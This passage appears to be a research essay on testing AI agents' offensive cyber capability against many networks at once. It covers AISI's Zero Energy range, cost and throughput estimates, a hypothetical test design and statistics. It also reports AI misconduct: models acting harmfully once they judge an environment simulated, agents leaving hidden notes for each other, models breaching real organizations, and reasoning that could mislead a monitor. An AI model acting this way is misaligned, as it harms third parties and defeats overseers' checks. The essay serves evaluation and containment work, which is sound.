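AISI has since built harder ranges. In December 2026 it published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company that does commercially sensitive research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI did not plant an attack route. The model started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to recover the stored password data of an administrator in the research division. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

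| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |

These figures are more useful for forecasting throughput than a success rate alone. By Little's law, an operator with 100 such attacks in progress would finish about 6.5 an hour with GPT-6.2 Astra, if the average time is close to the median. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, so the model's provider would have to process about 132,000 tokens per second for that operator. AISI did not test whether attacks can be run at anything like this scale.

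A perfect record on one network is also weak evidence of how a model would do on another. A fault in the range's router let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended, which could have helped them in every run. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no people or AI responding to alarms. However, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

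The third column of this table shows what separates these tests from a campaign:

| Test | Targets in the whole test | Targets in one run | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues (ARTEMIS) | one university | one | several agents, one organization |
| Singer and colleagues (MHBench) | 40 networks | one | one system moving through many hosts |
| Liu and colleagues | 15 applications, 8 networks | one | one agent on an application or moving through many hosts |
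| *RangeFactory* | 1,148 generated networks | one | one agent moving through many hosts |
| *CTFExplorer* | 40 web services | 40 | many agents, many services, one machine |
| *From Controlled to the Wild* | 3 applications | one | repeated attacks on one application |
| AISI | 3 networks | one | repeated attacks through many hosts |

### How AI companies and their evaluators report scale

In August 2026, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that AI could enable attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale". It announced in the same post that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra under its Preparedness Framework, which sets its safety thresholds. It based this on internal evaluations of coding and cybersecurity and on expert judgment.

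Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation whose main results are success rates, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of challenges. On CyScenarioBench, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware without planted weaknesses, it rose from 14 to 63 percent for easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent for medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent for hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, "Elite".

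Under the simple forecast, a rise in the success rate from 27 to 59 percent would give an operator about twice as many intrusions from the same number of attempts. Like other success rates, these figures don't include the operator's time. AISI's Zero Energy test also leaves it out, because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

A brief search found no published test in which one operator, with a fixed budget, attacks several separate organizations at once. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) describes a platform from the training company Hack The Box with "thousands" of targets, but that is the number available, not the number attacked at once. The results in the announcement come from an earlier contest, where AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges and fell far behind people on the final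 multi-step ones.

### Why such tests are rare

Realistic networks take a lot of skilled work to build. Six senior security experts, each with more than five years of experience, worked on the applications and eight networks of *AgentCyberRange*. The American security company SpecterOps helped AISI with Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. A test with 100 organizations, each the size of the average network in *AgentCyberRange*, would need almost 2,000 hosts. *RangeFactory* avoids most of this work by generating its networks, but this makes many of them alike.

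Running the test is expensive too. At the median costs for Zero Energy, attacking 100 networks of that kind once each would cost about $16,800 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $42,900 with GPT-6 Astra. That would give only one total, and because outcomes within a campaign can be linked, measuring how much the total varies would require repeating the whole campaign. Twenty repetitions would cost about $336,000 to $858,000, depending on the model. *From Controlled to the Wild* treats cost as an obstacle even with three small applications, and proposes testing on a cheaper selection of targets between full evaluations.

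Scoring becomes harder as targets become more realistic. A hidden flag or a marker file is easy to check, but real software also contains weaknesses that nobody has listed. The agents in *AgentCyberRange* found several of these, including a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program, and the researchers had to confirm them by hand. In the university test, each version of ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings. At that rate, 100 organizations would produce 1,100 findings, and checking them at ten minutes each would take about 183 hours. A test can save that time by setting one narrow goal, as Zero Energy does with its administrator's password, but then it measures only one stage of the funnel.

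The hardest requirement is that the organizations differ as real ones do. Zero Energy has no cloud services for managing logins, no real users and no leftover old systems, and AISI says networks entirely on a company's own premises are unusual today. *AgentCyberRange* leaves out phishing, cloud accounts and the Windows domains that many companies use. If the designers build 100 networks from one template, the same weakness may let an agent into all of them. If they instead guess how to vary the networks, their guesses will affect the correlation between outcomes, which is one of the main things the test should measure.

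Testing on real organizations would solve this problem, but each would have to give permission and would need its own safety precautions. During the university test, one researcher watched the agent at all times, ready to stop it, while a member of the IT department monitored the network. With the same precautions, a test on thirty organizations at once would need sixty people.

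## How a many-target test could be designed

This design is an illustration, and nobody has run it. One operator receives a list of 56 small networks set up to look like separate organizations. Each has its own name, staff, documents and addresses, and none is connected to the others. Forty have a way in. These form eight groups of five, and the networks in each group share a weakness, much as five real companies might run the same outdated product. The other 16 are decoys with no known way in, two for each group.

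The groups let the organizers measure how strongly outcomes are correlated and how much work agents save by reusing a method. The decoys add the dead ends that *CTFExplorer* lacked. Unlike the honeypots described earlier, they are meant to use up the attacker's time. The builders can make a decoy by copying a network from a group, repairing the weakness and changing its surface details. If an agent claims to have broken into a decoy, either the claim is false or the builders overlooked a flaw, which the rest of the group may share.

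Every campaign starts outside the networks, because gaining a foothold is one of the stages the test counts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test both outside and inside starts in the next version of Zero Energy.

### The clock and the budgets

Each campaign lasts 24 hours, so speed matters. Most of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy would have failed under this limit, since their median length was 42.6 hours.

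The networks have to suit the clock as well. If attacks were as short as Incalmo's successful ones, at 54 minutes or less, an operator working on five networks at a time would finish the list in about ten hours, and higher settings could only show an earlier finish. Networks that take an agent about eight hours would fit better. The operator works on 1, 5, 20 or 40 at once, in separate campaigns. If the agents never got in each other's way, they would complete this many attempts:

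| Networks at once | After 8 hours | After 16 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 56 (whole list) |
| 40 | 40 | 56 (whole list) | 56 |

Real attempts vary in length, so the software should start the next network as soon as a place is free. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

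The test needs a token cap because agents perform better with more compute. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance rose steadily with each multiplication of compute, with no plateau. Without a cap, nobody could tell whether a larger campaign did well because it ran in parallel or because it used more tokens on each network. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of use on Zero Energy, 56 eight-hour attempts would use about 2.1 billion tokens. A cap of 2 billion tokens, or roughly $4,600, would force the agents to give up on some networks early.

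The operator gets four hours of attention to spread over the 24 hours as they like. They do all reading and typing, including checking results, through a console that records the time spent. The earlier estimate from the GTG-1002 campaign was 8 minutes to 2 hours of attention for a target that goes through every stage. Four hours would cover 30 such intrusions at 8 minutes each, or two at 2 hours each. The test should show how many an operator can handle within that range before running out of time.

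### Three arms

Three arms attack the same networks:

- an operator with agents,
- an operator with ordinary scripts and no AI model, and
- agents that receive the list and the goal at launch and then work without an operator.

The scripts provide a baseline, which reports of real campaigns lack. Their operator may use any public tool but has to write everything else within the four hours, so preparation time counts in both arms. The scripts will probably do about as well attacking one network at a time as attacking 40 at once, since a script can finish with a network in minutes. The time it takes to write them is more likely to limit their results.

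Comparing runs with and without a human operator shows how the operator affects the results. Help Net Security reports that AISI ran Zero Energy without an operator and noted that a person steering the agent might improve the results. An operator could also make them worse, for example by leaving 20 agents waiting overnight for an approval.

The operators must be equally skilled in both arms, and the organizers must report their skill level. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which both novices and technical users found the harder capture-the-flag tasks very difficult, even with eight hours and a chatbot from August 2025. RAND says people without any expertise can now solve all of these tasks with agents. If agents close the gap between novices and experts, a test with novices will show a much larger gain over scripts than a test with experts.

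Nobody should run two campaigns on the same networks, because a returning operator would already know the weaknesses. With three repetitions of every combination, the two arms with operators need 24 people. Tokens for the two arms with agents would cost about $65,000 at Zero Energy prices. Campaigns that attack one network at a time need more repetitions than the others, because each completes only about three attempts. They also cost the least, at about $260 each.

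For each arm, the organizers plot the number of networks at each stage of the funnel against concurrency, operator minutes and hours elapsed. The plots can show why growth slows. If successes level off between 20 and 40 networks and the operator has used all four hours, the operator's attention is probably the limit. If the operator has time left but the agents spent hours waiting for the model, the limit is computing capacity. Forty agents working at GPT-6.2 Astra's pace would need about 53,000 tokens per second.

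### How precise the answer would be

Suppose the agents take full control of 12 of the 40 networks, or 30 percent. If the networks were independent, the 95 percent margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 14 percentage points.

They aren't independent, because five at a time share a weakness. With ρ = 0.5 within each group, the effective number of targets is

40 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 13,

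and the margin grows to 25 points. The true rate could then be anywhere from 5 to 55 percent. Even this is slightly optimistic, since with only eight groups the organizers also have to estimate how much groups differ. The usual correction replaces 1.96 with 2.36 and gives a margin of about 30 points.

The 0.5 is an assumption. It is close to the 0.45 and 0.6 estimated earlier for repeated attempts at the same target, so it is probably high for networks that share only a weakness.

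Organizers who want a smaller margin could add networks to the existing groups or build new groups. The table uses the simpler margin, calculated with 1.96.

| Design | Networks | Effective number | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 groups of 5 | 40 | 13 | 25 |
| 8 groups of 10 | 80 | 15 | 24 |
| 16 groups of 5 | 80 | 27 | 17 |
| 20 groups of 2 | 40 | 27 | 17 |
| 40 networks with nothing in common | 40 | 40 | 14 |

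Doubling the number of groups gains eight points, compared with one point for doubling the size of each group. A sixth network with the same weakness provides mostly the same information as the first five. Eight groups would count as at most 16 independent networks, even with unlimited copies in each group.

By this measure, 20 pairs are better than eight groups of five, with the same total number of networks. But the pairs need 20 different designs, and AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. At that pace, one team would need more than three years to build eight designs and more than eight years to build 20. Pairs also give the agents only one chance per group to reuse what they learned, so the organizers couldn't see whether agents compromise the third, fourth and fifth networks faster than the second. Easier networks, or generated ones as in *RangeFactory*, would make more groups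 affordable, and the money should go to adding groups first.

Comparing arms is easier than estimating a rate. If each arm had its own 40 networks, the margin of error on the difference between two arms would be about 35 percentage points. But because all arms attack the same networks, the organizers can compare the arms group by group. If agents and scripts were equally good, the agents would beat the scripts in all eight groups in only about one test in 256, ignoring ties.

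With three repetitions, a real difference may not be statistically significant. *From Controlled to the Wild* therefore recommends also reporting Cohen's d, which divides the difference by the ordinary variation between runs. In Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2*, a difference of 5.75 points between two agent systems missed the usual threshold (p = 0.09) but had a large d of 1.8. Because that d is based on runs on the same targets, it can't show whether the difference would hold on other targets, which is the larger uncertainty here.

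### Whether defenders respond

Nobody answered the alarms in Zero Energy, and Infosecurity Magazine quotes Peter Haigh as cautioning that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. In a many-target test, defenders can also warn each other, which could remove much of the advantage of attacking in parallel.

People could play the defenders. NATO's Locked Shields exercise in 2026 had places for 16 teams to protect a power-generation system under live attack, according to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*. Covering 56 networks for 24 hours in eight-hour shifts would take 168 teams. Software defenders are cheaper. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) used a simulated network with five coordinated software defenders that restore machines,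 isolate parts of the network and set up deceptions. Language models working alone could not sustain a multi-stage attack against them. These were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra, but the defenders would be reusable.

The main campaigns should record every alarm and let nobody respond. The organizers can then calculate which successes a response would have prevented. Suppose a group has five networks, and agents need 40 minutes from the first alarm in a network to take full control of it. Suppose also that defenders of the other four networks receive a warning after an hour and close the weakness. If the agents attack all five networks at once, all five fall. If they attack one after another, only the first falls. If the warning arrives after 30 minutes instead, only one network falls in either case, assuming its own defenders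 respond too late.

One set of logs is enough to repeat this calculation for any delay. The calculation leaves out how agents would adapt after being blocked, so its results should be checked against a few extra campaigns with active software defenders.

### Whether the networks should match the real internet

A target list chosen to resemble real organizations would give a forecast people could use directly, but nobody knows what such a list should contain. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British companies' networks on their own, but he doesn't estimate that share.

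The illustrative test instead deliberately covers a range of difficulty and reports results for each group, so readers can apply their own weights. If agents take over 60 percent of the networks in four groups and none in the other four, the average is 30 percent. But if only one in ten real organizations resembles the four weak groups, the forecast falls to 6 percent. The same results would support a higher forecast for a sector full of old systems.

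### Scoring partial success

A test could give points for each stage and add them up. Shaikh and colleagues do this to train their attacking system, which earns 0.5 points for scanning a machine and 5 for gaining user-level access to one. Those weights suit training, where a system needs rewards for intermediate steps. As a score for a campaign, they would make ten scans worth as much as one break-in, and a parallel campaign can produce thousands of scans.

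Counting the networks in which the agent reaches each stage avoids the problem. Every network holds a different random marker for each stage, so a marker copied from one network won't count in another. If an agent gets in by a route that the builders didn't plan, that should count as a success, but the sheet should list it separately because the networks in a group may not share the flaw that the agent used.

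### Networks that look alike

Agents should be able to notice when networks share a weakness, because real attackers benefit when two victims run the same product. But they shouldn't be able to tell that one builder made all 56 networks. The builders therefore need to vary the layout, operating systems, documents and names within each group. To check this, they can show an outsider only what the attackers see and ask which networks belong together. If the outsider groups the networks by the style of their invented staff lists, the networks need more work.

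Models may act differently when they treat a target as simulated. Anthropic recreated a test in which one of its models had harmed real systems, and found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions roughly 30 percent of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. A campaign against networks that look artificial might therefore succeed more often than the same campaign against real organizations, where the model might stop.

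Models can also misjudge whether their surroundings are real in ways a builder wouldn't predict. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model took the calendar date of 2026 as evidence that its surroundings were staged. Varying the networks reduces the cues but can't remove them all, so the organizers should search the logs for statements that the exercise is a simulation and report how often such statements appear.

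Agents may also pass information between networks without the organizers' knowledge. CyberScoop reported that in a test at AISI, some agents left public notes for each other on the code-sharing site GitHub. Any comparison of campaigns with and without shared notes is invalid if the agents have a hidden channel.

### A cheaper version by simulation

Organizers who can't run 56 networks at once could run the attack on each network separately and combine the results in a simulation. Five runs per network would make 280 runs and cost about $24,000. The log of each run would record the outcome, the time at each stage, the tokens used, the alarms, and every request for the operator, including how many minutes it took.

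The simulation then proceeds in four steps:

1. Draw one recorded run for each network on the list.
2. Start as many as the chosen concurrency allows, and start the next whenever one ends.
3. Make each request wait until the simulated operator is free, and stop answering after four hours.
4. Count the networks at each stage after 24 hours, then repeat the whole process thousands of times.

If the operator must give five answers for each network, and each answer takes six minutes, 40 networks need 20 hours of the operator's time. The operator has four hours, which is enough for eight networks.

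The organizers must not pool all the runs into a single success rate, because that would understate how much the number of successes varies when results within a group of networks are correlated. If an agent attacks 40 networks with a 30 percent chance of success on each, it succeeds on 12 on average. The standard deviation is 2.9 successes if the results are independent, but 5.0 if the networks fall into groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group. To reproduce the larger spread, the simulation has to draw whole groups at random before drawing runs within them.

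The number of runs each network needs depends on the agent. Ethiack found that 75 percent of PentAGI's correct findings appeared in all three runs, while Strix, using the same model, found different things each time. Five runs would therefore give a much better estimate of PentAGI's performance than of Strix's.

Ethiack also measured how well a cheaper selection of targets could stand in for the full set. The results from a selection that cost about 40 percent as much had a correlation of over 80 percent with the full results. But the company picked the best selection after seeing the scores, so the correlation overstates the agreement to expect on new data, and it tested only its own agent. Cutting targets would also be a poor way to save money here, because a test with too few groups can't measure how much organizations differ.

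In a simulation, attacks on different targets interfere with each other only in ways the programmer has included. Agents in separate runs can't use up each other's share of the model provider's capacity, share discoveries, or trip an alarm that protects another network. The simulated operator never confuses two victims, and surprises like the network-port clash in the PaperCut campaign never arise.

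The simulated curve is therefore best used as a forecast of results without these effects. If it predicts 15 successes against 20 networks at once and repeated real campaigns average 12, interference probably prevented about three successes. A few real campaigns against 20 and 40 networks would be enough for that comparison.

### Keeping the attacks inside the range

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three real organizations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that this happened in six of 141,006 runs. The two organizations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the access. Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It found no others as severe in a search of about 481 million transcripts.

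Irregular, which had built the environments, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations were affected. The illustrative test includes about 780 attempts by agents, so at that rate the chance of at least one such incident would be up to about 8 percent.

The rate could be far higher if a range has an open path to the internet. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in a test the same month, and its technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026), reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts. AISI believes none of them succeeded. At that rate, a single campaign against 56 networks would produce about nine such actions.

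Mistakes are more likely and harder to notice when a test has more targets. With about 20 machines in each network, the organizers have over 1,100 machines to check. If they build the networks from one template, a mistake in the template leaves all of them open. A real company's name is also easier to overlook among 56 invented names than in the log of a test with one target.

Before each campaign, the organizers should try to connect from every machine to addresses outside the range, and start only if every attempt fails. A short trial with agents isn't an adequate check, because Irregular's incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a run, and Anthropic's four involved runs of 10 to 34 hours. Siddik recommends listing all tools, credentials and exit paths, testing those paths before the run, keeping network records, and deciding in advance who can pause the test and who must notify anyone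 affected. Irregular adds that organizers must recheck invented company names before each run, because somebody may have registered one since the last run.

American agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026 that supports the same approach. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it includes strict limits on which addresses agents can reach, single-use equipment, and a risk assessment before the run. The guidance also suggests placing canaries, or tripwires, to reveal when an agent has gone outside its bounds, and checking that all containment works before a restart, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

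Nobody can read every command in a campaign against 40 networks at once, so software should stop the whole campaign at the first connection to an address that isn't on the list of permitted addresses. The software should ignore the agent's explanation for the connection, since Anthropic found that the reasoning in one incident would have persuaded one of the company's own monitors that nothing real was at stake.

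All of this is simpler when the agents have no internet access, as in Zero Energy. Irregular argues that some threat scenarios are less realistic without it, because real attackers use the internet. The illustrative test still keeps the agents offline and gives them local copies of public tools and manuals. Because they are offline, the test can't measure how well they find targets for themselves.

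### The result sheet

SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every evaluation should leave a record, so that a buyer can later check whether a faulty configuration affected the evaluation. The sheet below combines such a record with the results of one campaign, in which an operator's agents attack 20 networks at once. All values are invented.

| Figure to publish | Invented example |
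|---|---|
| Model, software and configuration | exact versions, settings, and who approved them |
| Model safeguards; refusals | off; none |
| Operator's skill | five years of security testing |
| Starting position | outside, no passwords |
| Targets | 40 networks in 8 groups, 16 decoys |
| Listed, reachable, attempted | 56, 56, 56 |
| Foothold, data taken, full control | 19, 15, 12 |
| Success rate for full control | 12 of 40 (30%), margin about 30 points |
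| Full control by group | 5, 3, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| ρ and effective number of targets | 0.5 and 13 |
| Full control in each repetition | 12, 8, 13 |
| Throughput for full control | 0.5 an hour over 24 hours |
| Networks in progress | average 18.7, peak 20 |
| Time waiting for the operator; for the model | 30 hours; 14 hours |
| Operator minutes | 228 in total, 19 per full control |
| Tokens and cost | 1.92 billion, $4,400 (about $367 per full control) |
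| Claims of full control | 17, of which 5 false (3 at decoys) |
| Same setting with scripts; with agents alone | 4; 9 |
| Forecast by simulation | 15 |
| Full control if a warning had gone out within an hour | 5 |
| Logs stating that the exercise was a simulation | 21 of 56 attempts |
| Machines tested for outside connections | 1,120, with 2 open paths closed before the start |
| Connections outside the range | none |
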